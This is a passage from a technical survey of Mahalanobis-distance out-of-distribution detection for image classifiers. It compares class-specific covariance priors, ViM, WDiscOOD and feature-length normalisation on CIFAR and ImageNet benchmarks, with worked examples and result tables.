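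Rippel and colleagues stabilized their estimates by mixing in a multiple of the identity matrix. Linderman and colleagues pull each class covariance towards $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ instead. They use the Dirichlet process mixture that they had connected to the relative score, but give every cluster its own covariance, drawn from a common distribution centred on the shared one. For a class with $N_c$ images, the estimate is approximately

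$$\hat\Sigma_c=\frac{m\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}+N_c\,\Sigma_c}{m+N_c}$$

The number $m$ sets the strength of the prior, which acts like $m$ extra images whose covariance is the shared one. As $m$ goes from near zero to very large, the estimate for each class moves from its own covariance to the shared one. With $m=1{,}300$, an ImageNet class would end up about halfway between. If the shared covariance is invertible, any positive $m$ makes each class's estimate invertible too. An iterative algorithm finds the $m$ that makes the training features most probable, so it needs no OOD data.

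Linderman and colleagues tried three forms of this model:

- The full model estimates a complete covariance matrix for each class, with one strength $m$ for the whole matrix.
- The diagonal model estimates only a variance per feature and class, which for ImageNet means 768,000 numbers instead of 295 million. The prior can have a different strength for each feature. To make the diagonal form more realistic, they first rotate the features so that the shared covariance is diagonal.
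- The coupled diagonal model adds one scale factor per class, which widens or narrows all its variances together. They introduced it because ImageNet classes with an unusually large variance in one direction tended to have large variances in most others.

Linderman and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with two features and ten classes of 20 training points each. When the class covariances differed strongly, all three models beat the relative score, and the full model did best. A relative score with an independently estimated covariance per class did well only with enough points per class, and the advantage of the prior shrank as the number of points grew. The test favours the full model because the researchers generated the data from it, and two features are far too few to reveal problems with large matrices.

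Real features gave a more mixed picture. These are average AUROCs in per cent on the OpenOOD benchmark, with the same networks as in their comparison of the class-wise and relative scores:

| Trained on | OOD sets | Relative score | Full | Diagonal | Coupled diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 89.83 | 90.63 | 89.14 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.42 | 93.50 | 90.86 | 90.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.17 | 79.22 | 79.22 | 78.05 |
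| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.97 | 81.20 | 82.88 | 79.29 |
| ImageNet | near | 80.03 | 70.66 | 80.60 | 80.98 |
| ImageNet | far | 92.59 | 86.31 | 90.85 | 90.72 |

On CIFAR-10, where each class has about ten images per feature, the full model is best on both near and far OOD. Its 0.8-point lead on near OOD is small but larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.2 to 0.3. On CIFAR-100, no form of separate covariance beats the relative score.

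On ImageNet, the full model loses more than nine points on near OOD, and its accuracy as a classifier drops from 80.4% to 76.8%. Linderman and colleagues suspect that it overfits despite the prior, and that a single strength for the prior is too crude for such a large matrix. A shortage of images can't be the whole explanation, because the full model loses only one point on near OOD on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per feature.

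To see whether the number of features was the cause, they kept only the leading principal components of the 768 ImageNet features and varied how many they kept. The full model stopped improving at 128 features, and the two diagonal models did considerably better. The diagonal model beat the shared-covariance version of the mixture at every number of features on near OOD, but only at small numbers on far OOD. Classification accuracy levelled off at about 256 features.

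The coupled diagonal model's near-OOD result on ImageNet, 80.98% against 80.03%, is the best case for separate covariances on a large dataset. Most of the gain comes from SSB-hard, one of the two test sets, where the AUROC rises from 72.79% to 74.47%. On the other, NINCO, the two scores differ by only 0.2 points. The gain also depends on first scaling and rotating the features, without which the coupled model reaches only 79.48%. On CIFAR-10, the same preparation lowers the model's near-OOD average from 90.06% to 88.30%. Deciding whether to prepare the features this way would thus require OOD examples, even though fitting the model either way does not.

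## Which directions in feature space reveal an unseen class

Every score compared so far adds up deviations along many feature directions, and the scores differ mainly in how much weight each direction gets. Kamoi and Kobayashi attributed the detection of house numbers to low-variance directions that a CIFAR-10 classifier barely uses. But Ren and colleagues found that high-variance directions were the useful ones for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 network. Part of the disagreement arises because the two papers measure variance with different covariance matrices.

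### Variance and class separation are different properties

Suppose two equal-sized classes have two features. Feature A has a variance of 4 within each class and the same mean in both. Feature B has a variance of 0.04 within each class, and its mean is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. Only B separates the classes, but A ranks first by within-class variance and also by overall variance, which is 4 for A and 1.04 for B.

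The fit subtracts the class means before it computes the within-class covariance, so the eigenvectors of that matrix don't show where the means lie. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, all 1,024 features have the same within-class variance, so ranking directions by that variance could not pick out the one informative feature. Ranking them by overall variance would put that feature first.

Ren and colleagues analysed their CIFAR-100 network using eigenvectors of the within-class covariance, while Kamoi and Kobayashi used the overall covariance to test which components matter for classification. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rank directions by how strongly they affect the logits, using a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights. They point out that there is no theoretical reason for the directions of least variance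 to be the ones with little effect on the classifier. In the example above, a classifier would ignore A, which has the most variance.

The relative score depends on yet another set of directions. Once the shared terms cancel, it uses a feature vector $z$ only through its projections onto the vectors

$$\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu)$$

These are the softmax weights that Lee and colleagues' Gaussian model implies, up to a vector common to all classes. Under that model, the differences between the logits therefore contain all the information in the relative score, although the score uses it differently. This may be why the score stayed within a point of the softmax baseline in both of Ren and colleagues' CIFAR experiments.

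### Evidence from CIFAR-100

In a network with 640 features, Ren and colleagues found that only the top 120 within-class eigenvectors separated the two datasets. Each direction adds about 1 to the squared distance of a typical training image, so the 520 uninformative directions contribute about 81% of the total. The noise from these directions explains why the partial distance worked best with only the top 76 directions.

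According to Ren and colleagues, the top directions are useful because they separate the classes. This is consistent with the dimension counts, since the means of 100 classes span at most 99 dimensions, which is between 76 and 120. But although the directions with high within-class variance also separate the classes in this network, feature B above shows that this need not be true elsewhere.

### Evidence from ImageNet networks

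Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, whose 2026 revision has the title *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated this kind of analysis for several pretrained vision networks. They define the separation along eigenvector $i$ as

$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\!\left[\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\!\left[\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}\right]$$

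where $y_i$ is the deviation from the class mean, $\lambda_i$ is the variance, and the averages run over OOD and in-distribution images. They also computed the FPR95 of partial distances, adding directions one at a time from the high-variance end and then from the low-variance end.

No fixed cut-off would suit all the networks. Some reached their best FPR95 with few directions, while others needed nearly all of them. A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes, did best using only the half of the directions with the lowest variance.

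The result for this transformer, ViT-In21k, seems to support Kamoi and Kobayashi, but the relative score also helps it a lot. Janiak and colleagues report that average FPR95 over five OOD sets falls from 53.2% with the class-wise score to 39.8% with the relative score. If low-variance directions were simply the ones that don't separate the classes, the subtraction should hurt detection, because it gives such directions little weight. Both results make sense if this network's low-variance directions resemble feature B, with little spread inside each class and comparatively large gaps between class means. The ablation can't confirm this because it ranks directions by variance, not class separation.

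Large separation along individual directions did not guarantee good detection. Janiak and colleagues compared two versions of BEiTv2, a vision transformer, one fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other on ImageNet-21k. The 1,000-class version had larger separations under the class-wise, single-Gaussian and relative distances, but its FPR95 was no better and sometimes worse.

One possible reason is that $S_i$ compares averages, while FPR95 depends on how many OOD images fall below a threshold. With 512 Gaussian features, the 95% threshold on squared distance is about 566. If a shift raises the expected squared distance of every OOD image by 100, the detector wrongly accepts about 11% of them. If the shift instead adds 500 for one fifth of the OOD images and nothing for the rest, the average separation is still 100, but the detector accepts 76%.

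Studies of other kinds of image also disagree about which directions are most useful. *MaRS* (2026) analysed its detector's residuals for medical images and found that, relative to normal variation, OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) hypothesises that changes in the colour of an unfamiliar artefact move features mainly along high-variance directions. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it would give these changes too little weight.

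### A class that only the cancelled directions reveal

In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the unseen class differs from the known classes only in the direction that separates the known classes from each other. In an example of the opposite case, the two known classes again have means of −1 and +1 on the first of 1,024 independent features, and every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The unseen class has the same distribution as the second known class on the first feature, but 20% more variance on each of the other 1,023.

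After whitening, a known input has an average class-wise score of 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. An unseen input averages

$$1+1.2\times 1{,}023\approx 1{,}229$$

with a standard deviation of about 54. A random unseen input therefore scores about 205 higher than a random known one, and this difference has a standard deviation of about 71. The resulting AUROC is 99.8%. The single-Gaussian score also reaches 99.8%, because it treats the 1,023 features in the same way and the first feature adds an average of 1 for both groups.

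Those 1,023 features cancel out of the relative score, which therefore depends only on the first feature. The unseen class is identical to a known one in that feature, so the score's AUROC is 50%. An ideal softmax classifier for the two known classes would also use only the first feature, so its confidence would not help detect the unseen class either.

No single feature gives the unseen class away. One feature with 20% more variance has an AUROC of only 52.9% by itself, and the near-perfect result comes from adding up 1,023 weak signals. It also depends on how many features carry the signal and in which direction their variance changes (AUROC in per cent):

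| Variance of the unseen class on the other 1,023 features | Single-Gaussian | Class-wise | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more on all of them | 99.8 | 99.8 | 50 |
| 20% more on 100 of them, unchanged on the rest | 62 | 62 | 50 |
| 20% less on all of them | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 50 |

In the second row, a partial distance over the 100 affected features would reach 82%, but finding those features requires examples of the unseen class. In the last row, the unseen inputs lie closer to a class mean than known inputs do, so the class-wise score almost always rates them as more normal. Keeping the cancelled directions therefore helps only with unseen inputs that deviate more than known ones.

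### How many directions cancel

With $K$ classes and $D$ features, at least $D-(K-1)$ whitened directions cancel out of the relative score. This means at least 503 directions cancel for ten classes and 512 features, and at least 541 for the CIFAR-100 network with 640 features. With 1,000 classes and 768 features, there may be none that cancel.

In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested both scores on three ImageNet networks, so we can compare the count with their results. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, computed after scaling every feature vector to length 1.

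| Network | Features | Directions that must cancel | Far OOD, class-wise | Far OOD, relative | Near OOD, class-wise | Near OOD, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 0 | 93.29 | 92.64 | 79.87 | 80.07 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 0 | 93.67 | 92.44 | 78.92 | 79.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,049 | 95.13 | 85.22 | 74.71 | 75.75 |

On far OOD, the subtraction lowers detection performance by about one point in the networks where no direction has to cancel, and by ten points in ResNet-50, where at least 1,049 do. ResNet-50 is also the only convolutional network of the three, so the number of directions that cancel may not fully explain its larger drop. On near OOD, the subtraction slightly improves detection in all three networks.

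Without the scaling, the order for ResNet-50 reverses, with a far-OOD AUROC of 74.10% for the class-wise score and 86.17% for the relative score. Scaling raised the class-wise score's AUROC by 21 points but changed the relative score's by only one. Since the two scores differ mostly in the cancelled directions, those directions probably contributed more noise than signal before the scaling and the reverse after it. Whether to keep them can therefore depend on how the features are prepared, even for the same network and OOD images.

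### ViM: a residual added to the logits

Some detectors score the two groups of directions separately and then combine the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) observe in *ViM* that logits lose information. When the last layer has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, features can change along at least 1,048 directions without changing the logits, so a score based on logits will miss anything unusual about an image in those directions. Feature-space scores retain this information but ignore what the classifier has learned about individual classes.

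ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

1. It moves the origin of feature space so that each logit is a plain inner product between the feature vector and a class's weights, with no bias term.
2. It finds the $D_P$ directions along which the training features are largest on average, measured from this origin. These span the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 dimensions if there are more than 1,500 features and 512 otherwise.
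3. For a new image, it computes the length $\rho$ of the part of the feature vector outside that subspace, called the residual.
4. It multiplies $\rho$ by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the scaled residual and the largest logit have the same average over the training images.
5. It adds $\alpha\rho$ to the list of logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the OOD score.

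Ranking images by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by

$$\alpha\rho-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{l_k}$$

where $l_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The second term is large when the classifier recognises a familiar class. For example, suppose the largest logit averages 10 and the residual averages 5, so $\alpha=2$. An image with a residual of 5 and a second term of 10 scores 0, a probability of 50% for the extra class. With a residual of 8 and the same logits it scores 6, a probability of 99.8%.

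Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual does not divide by the variance in each direction. It therefore doesn't magnify deviations along the directions with the least variance, even when those deviations are unusual.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets include Texture (close-up photographs of surfaces) and iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species). They compiled another, OpenImage-O, from a general photo collection and had people check every image. AUROCs are in per cent, and "logits alone" means the second term of the formula.

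| OOD set | Logits alone | Residual alone | Class-wise | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 81.09 | 97.66 | 97.33 | 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 85.70 | 89.30 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 83.10 | 91.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 80.37 | 83.87 |
| Average | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 | 90.91 |

The residual works very well on textures but poorly on species, and the combination beats both of its parts on every set. Species images had the smallest average residual of the four sets, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures. Wang and colleagues suggest that this limits ViM on iNaturalist, where two other detectors did better. On a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, ViM averaged 96.23%, barely above the class-wise score's 96.02%.

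None of these four sets is among the near-OOD sets in current benchmarks, where ViM is weaker. For ResNet-50, Shin and Kim measured a far-OOD AUROC of 92.61% for ViM and 85.23% for the highest softmax probability. On near OOD, ViM scored lower, at 72.04% against 76.02%. Its near-OOD score was also slightly lower on Swin-T, but higher on ViT-B/16.

### WDiscOOD: distances in two whitened subspaces

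ViM's principal subspace depends on how large the features are, not on how well a direction separates the classes. WDiscOOD, the detector by Chen and colleagues, splits the whitened features by class separation instead. Written out, its score is

$$\min_c\lVert g-\mu_c^{g}\rVert+\alpha\,\lVert h-\mu^{h}\rVert$$

where $g$ is the part of the whitened feature vector in the separating directions and $h$ is the rest, $\mu_c^g$ is the mean of class $c$ in the first part, and $\mu^h$ is the mean of all training data in the second. The weight $\alpha$ is unrelated to the constant in ViM.

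WDiscOOD works well on both the simulation by Ren and colleagues and its mirror image. The distances of known inputs over the 1,023 uninformative features average 32, and their standard deviation is only 0.7 because taking the square root compresses the noise. In the original simulation, the informative feature raises the distance in the first part from about 0.8 to 8, far more than this noise. In the mirror image, the distance in the second part rises from 32 to 35. With $\alpha=1$, the AUROC is nearly 100% in the original simulation and about 99% in the mirror image. The class-wise score reaches only 83% in the original simulation, and the relative score is at chance in the mirror image.

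On real images the gains are smaller. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over six OOD sets for ImageNet:

| Network | Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ViM | 84.91 | 53.70 |
| ResNet-50 | Class-wise | 86.64 | 53.20 |
| ResNet-50 | WDiscOOD | 87.23 | 49.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViM | 94.25 | 27.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class-wise | 94.27 | 27.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | WDiscOOD | 94.44 | 26.38 |

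The ResNet-50 comparison is not quite fair to ViM. The term ViM takes from the logits had an AUROC of 49.84% on this network, no better than chance, so the 2.3-point lead over ViM may reflect an unusual set of weights. On ViT-B/16, where that term worked well, the lead was only 0.2 points.

The second part alone had an average AUROC of 86.56% on ResNet-50 and 93.72% on ViT-B/16, compared with 84.01% and 92.44% for ViM's residual alone. For ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues put 1,000 directions in the first part, enough to hold all differences between the class means. The second part is therefore essentially what the relative score cancels, and it detects these OOD images nearly as well as the full WDiscOOD score. For ViT-B/16 they used 500 directions, so some weaker class differences remain in the second part.

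The two parts also detect different images. By FPR95, the separating directions worked better on iNaturalist and the scene datasets SUN and Places, while the remaining directions worked better on Texture, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. The scene results are less reliable because, as Wang and colleagues note, many of those images are indistinguishable from ImageNet's own. But the contrast between species and textures matches the results for ViM's residual, even though the two methods split the space differently. A plausible reason for the contrast is that a photograph of an unfamiliar species still shows a whole organism, as many ImageNet images do, whereas a close-up of a surface lacks the objects and scenes common to ImageNet images. The usual division into near and far OOD doesn't predict the contrast, since the benchmark that Shin and Kim use counts both iNaturalist and Texture as far OOD.

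### Directions specific to one class

For near OOD, the useful directions may differ from class to class. Shin and Kim argue that far-OOD images mostly fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them much as images from known classes do. An unusual combination of values along those features can still reveal a near-OOD image.

Shin and Kim look for such combinations in 16 directions per class. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they keep the 16 directions that are most active on its training images. To measure how unusual a new image is, they compute its distance under a Gaussian with the predicted class's own covariance, using only that class's 16 directions. They put this distance and an existing detector's score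 on a common scale, then add the distance to the score at half weight.

Their ablation varies the directions and the covariance separately. The existing detector here is the class-wise score on features scaled to length 1. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in per cent.

| Added distance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| 16 random directions, own covariance | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
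| 16 most active directions, shared covariance | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| 16 most active directions, own covariance | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| 16 principal components of the class, own covariance | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |
| All directions, own covariance with shrinkage | 80.52 | 75.58 | 79.11 |

The choice of directions matters, because random ones add nothing. The autoencoder matters less, because each class's principal components do slightly better than the autoencoder's directions on two of the three networks. Using all directions helps less than using 16 well-chosen ones, even when shrinkage stabilises the estimates.

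Zöngür and colleagues also found that the directions with a strong effect on the logits help detect near-OOD inputs. For detectors that adjust the features before computing logits, they improved performance by removing the directions with little effect before the adjustment. For far OOD, these weak directions separated known from unknown images better than the full feature vector did. They attribute this to training, which pulls even unfamiliar images towards the known classes along the strong directions but has almost no effect along the weak ones.

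Shin and Kim's experiment suggests that good directions alone do not always improve detection much. On ResNet-50, using the 16 most active directions raises near-OOD AUROC by only 0.08 points with the shared covariance, but by 3.5 points when each class has its own covariance.

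## Whether real features match the shared Gaussian model

The class-wise and relative scores are based on the assumptions that the training features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, since classes can be Gaussian with different covariances, or share a covariance but have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

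### Comparing the covariances of 1,000 classes

Linderman and colleagues tested the assumption of equal covariance on the ImageNet features of a vision transformer. They estimated a covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 classes and compared every pair using the Förstner–Moonen distance:

$$\delta(\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2)=\sqrt{\sum_i(\log\lambda_i)^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$, and each is the ratio of the two classes' variances in one direction. The distance is zero if the matrices are equal. A direction in which one class has twice the variance of the other adds about 0.48 under the square root.

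Covariance estimates from finite samples differ even when the true covariances are equal. To get a baseline for this difference, Linderman and colleagues simulated estimates for Gaussian classes that share one true covariance and have the average ImageNet class size, about 1,300 images. They kept only the top 128 principal components, for which the distance between two such estimates is about 5 by chance. The distances between covariance estimates for real classes were systematically larger.

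This baseline assumes a Gaussian shape. Variances estimated from heavy-tailed data are less accurate, so heavy tails could also increase the distances. Shuffling the centred images among the classes would have given a baseline without this assumption.

The coupled diagonal model of Linderman and colleagues reflects a pattern in how these classes differ. A class with more variance than average in one direction tends to have more in nearly all the others, except for the few directions that separate the classes best. The classes therefore differ largely in their overall spread.

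Müller and Hein measure the mismatch with a single number. For class $c$, the matrix

$$A_c=\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1/2}\,(\Sigma_c-\Sigma_{\text{within}})\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1/2}$$

holds the relative deviations of the class's covariance from the shared one. The deviation score is the average squared deviation along a random direction $u$ of length 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+(\operatorname{tr}A_c)^2}{D(D+2)}$$

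They then average this over the classes. A class with 50% more variance in every direction contributes 0.25. If a class has 50% more variance in half of 1,024 directions and 50% less in the other half, a random direction mixes the two, so the class contributes only 0.0005. A high score therefore mostly reflects differences in the classes' overall variance, the same pattern that Linderman and colleagues found.

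The score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, another vision transformer. It was only 0.05 for ViT-augreg, a transformer trained with a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The square roots of these scores give the typical deviation of class variances from the shared ones, which is about 51%, 49% and 22% respectively. If the classes were Gaussian with equal covariances and 1,300 images each, sampling error alone would give a score of about 0.0015, so the equal-covariance assumption fails even for ViT-augreg.

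Detection quality differs in the same direction. With NINCO as the OOD set, the class-wise score has an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on ViT-augreg, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

### Feature length as a test of the Gaussian shape

In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian have nearly the same length. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the squared length has mean and variance

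$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_i(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2),\qquad \operatorname{Var}\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_i(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32 and its standard deviation is only 0.7. Each feature varies a lot, but the variations average out in the sum. If a few directions hold most of the variance, they average out less.

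Müller and Hein therefore simulated feature lengths from a Gaussian model with SwinV2-B's class means and shared covariance, and compared them with the lengths of the real training features. The simulated lengths varied little within a class, while the real ones varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. ViT-augreg was again the exception, with lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

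They also checked whether the features looked Gaussian along single directions. After subtracting the class means and dividing by the standard deviation, they compared the quantiles of the features with those of a standard normal distribution. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B had much heavier tails than a Gaussian in all three directions shown.

This second check can't separate the two assumptions, because pooling Gaussian classes of different widths also produces heavy tails. Suppose half the classes have variance 0.25 and half have variance 1.75, for an average of 1. About 1.2% of the pooled values then lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian. The wide spread of lengths within individual classes is better evidence against the Gaussian shape, since a wider covariance alone would not usually cause it.

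### Why short feature vectors pass as normal

The length of a feature vector also affects its score. For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that short vectors had small Mahalanobis distances and long ones had large distances, whether or not the image was OOD. To test whether length was the cause, they multiplied the feature vectors of the OOD images, which came from NINCO, by a constant and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when the vectors were doubled in length and none when they were halved. It also caught none when the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero vector.

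The all-zero vector can look normal even though it lies at the centre of no class, because typical members of a class don't lie at its centre either. With 1,024 features, a normal image deviates a little from its class mean in every direction, so its squared distance from the mean is about 1,024. Any vector with a smaller squared distance looks more normal than a typical training image.

Suppose the nearest class mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 400 from the origin. An OOD vector deviates from this mean by a squared distance of 1,500, at right angles to the line from the origin to the mean, so the detector flags it. Halving the vector halves the deviation but also moves the vector halfway from the class mean to the origin. The new squared distance is

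$$\frac{1{,}500}{4}+\frac{400}{4}=475$$

which is far below that of a normal image. The all-zero vector scores 400.

Müller and Hein attribute the link between length and score to the large differences in average length between classes. Classes with long vectors tend to vary more, which inflates the shared covariance. A vector near a class with short vectors then seems close to that class under the shared covariance, even if it lies well outside it.

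This explains a failure that Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported. They tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as plain black ones, and Mahalanobis-based detectors accepted many of them. An image with almost no variation in colour often produces small activations throughout the network and therefore a short feature vector. With failure defined as an FPR95 of 10% or more, the class-wise score failed on 5 of the 17 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pre-trained with CLIP.

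Müller and Hein found that the natural OOD images in NINCO often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, contrary to earlier work that treated short vectors as a sign of OOD inputs. A detector that flagged only short vectors would therefore catch black images but miss many OOD photographs.

### Dividing each vector by its length

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length:

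$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

They divide each training feature vector by its length before fitting the class means and the shared covariance, and do the same to every new input's features before scoring it. This step needs no tuning. If one class has vectors twice as long as another but the same spread of directions, its variance is four times as large before the division and equal afterwards.

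The division brought the pooled features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B closer to a Gaussian. It also eliminated the failures on synthetic images for all three networks. The table compares the deviation score with the FPR95 of the class-wise score on NINCO, before and after the division.

| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95 before (%) | FPR95 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
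| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ViT-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |

SwinV2-B and ViT-augreg fit the explanation well, but the deviation score does not predict detection performance in general. ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the highest deviations and the lowest FPR95 before the division. ViT-augreg2, a differently fine-tuned relative of ViT-augreg, has a moderate deviation and the worst FPR95. Across the 11 networks for which Müller and Hein report both figures, the rank correlation between deviation and FPR95 is below 0.1. The reduction in deviation predicts the reduction in FPR95 somewhat better, with a rank correlation of about 0.45, but 11 networks are too few for a firm conclusion.

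The evidence that the division helps is much stronger than the evidence for why it helps. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks. The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, over five OOD sets and on one of them, NINCO, alone.

| Score | Five sets, original | Five sets, normalised | NINCO, original | NINCO, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | 42.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| Relative | 41.8 | 38.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |
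| ViM | 41.9 | – | 54.9 | – |
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7 | – | 58.9 | – |

Over the five sets, the class-wise score improved on 41 of the 44 networks and the relative score on 39. The class-wise FPR95 of one unusual network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the average gain would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

The relative score gains less from normalisation, probably because its subtraction already cancels the effect of length in many directions. After normalisation, the two scores are almost equal on NINCO, where the relative score had been better.

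The three networks that got worse are two augreg transformers and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The feature lengths in the augreg transformers already caused few problems, so normalisation had little to correct. On the ResNet-50, normalisation reduced near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. Length can be a sign that an input is OOD, and dividing by it removes that information.

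The improvement also appears on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. This average gain is slightly larger than the one on ImageNet, although Müller and Hein describe the CIFAR-100 differences as smaller.

### Dividing by a power of the length

Since removing length helps most networks and hurts a few, a natural next step is to adjust how much of it to remove. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak and colleagues divide by a power of the length:

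$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Dividing $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta=1$ every vector has length 1. For two vectors of lengths 20 and 40, $\beta=0.5$ reduces the ratio of their lengths from 2 to about 1.4. A negative $\beta$ increases this ratio, and a $\beta$ above 1 makes the longer vector the shorter one.

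When Janiak and colleagues searched for the best exponent between −2 and 2 using OOD images, the answer varied widely between networks and OOD sets. A real deployment has no such images, so they developed a rule that uses only held-out training data. For each candidate $\beta$, they compute two properties of the rescaled features:

- The local dimension $m$ describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a feature vector multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^m$, the features locally fill $m$ dimensions. The estimate uses the 50 nearest neighbours.
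- The spectral slope $s$ describes how fast the within-class variances fall from the largest to the smallest. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues in order.

They multiply $m$ by $|s|$ and plot the product against $\beta$. The curve usually has a single peak or valley. The rule picks the interior value of $\beta$ at which the product differs most from the average of its values at the two endpoints.

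The table shows FPR95 in per cent for the class-wise score, averaged over five OOD sets. The first row also averages over 12 ImageNet networks, and the other two rows show the individual networks that normalisation harmed most.

| Network | Unscaled | Length 1 | Chosen exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |

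The chosen exponent improves on normalisation by only 0.7 points on average, and these two networks account for more than 70% of that gain. The rule just matches the unscaled result on both, so its main benefit is avoiding the harm normalisation can do. The averages for the relative score are even closer, at 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%.

The theory supports the rule only loosely, so the case for the rule depends on the FPR95 results. Janiak and colleagues argue that the local dimension and the slope indicate how much the scores of normal images vary. For each network, they fitted a formula with these two quantities and the curvature of the spectrum. The median rank correlation between the formula and the actual variation was 0.54, with large differences between networks. Across networks, a lower product goes with better detection, but within a network the rule usually picks the exponent with the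 highest product.

### Ranking and thresholds under a false model

Good benchmark results are weak evidence that features are Gaussian. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, and many non-Gaussian distributions lead to the same order, so a false model can still rank inputs well. Linderman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the good results of Mahalanobis scores on transformer features make the Gaussian assumption reasonable.

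Mahalanobis distance can rank inputs correctly even when the features are not Gaussian. The multivariate $t$ distribution, for example, has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but its density also falls as the Mahalanobis distance grows. If every class follows the same $t$ distribution around its own mean, ranking inputs by distance to the nearest mean gives the same order as ranking them by their highest class density.

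However, the theoretical threshold is far too low. With 512 Gaussian features, 5% of normal images have a squared distance above 566. If the features instead follow a $t$ distribution with the same covariance and 10 degrees of freedom, about 30% do. Setting the threshold on held-out images avoids this error.

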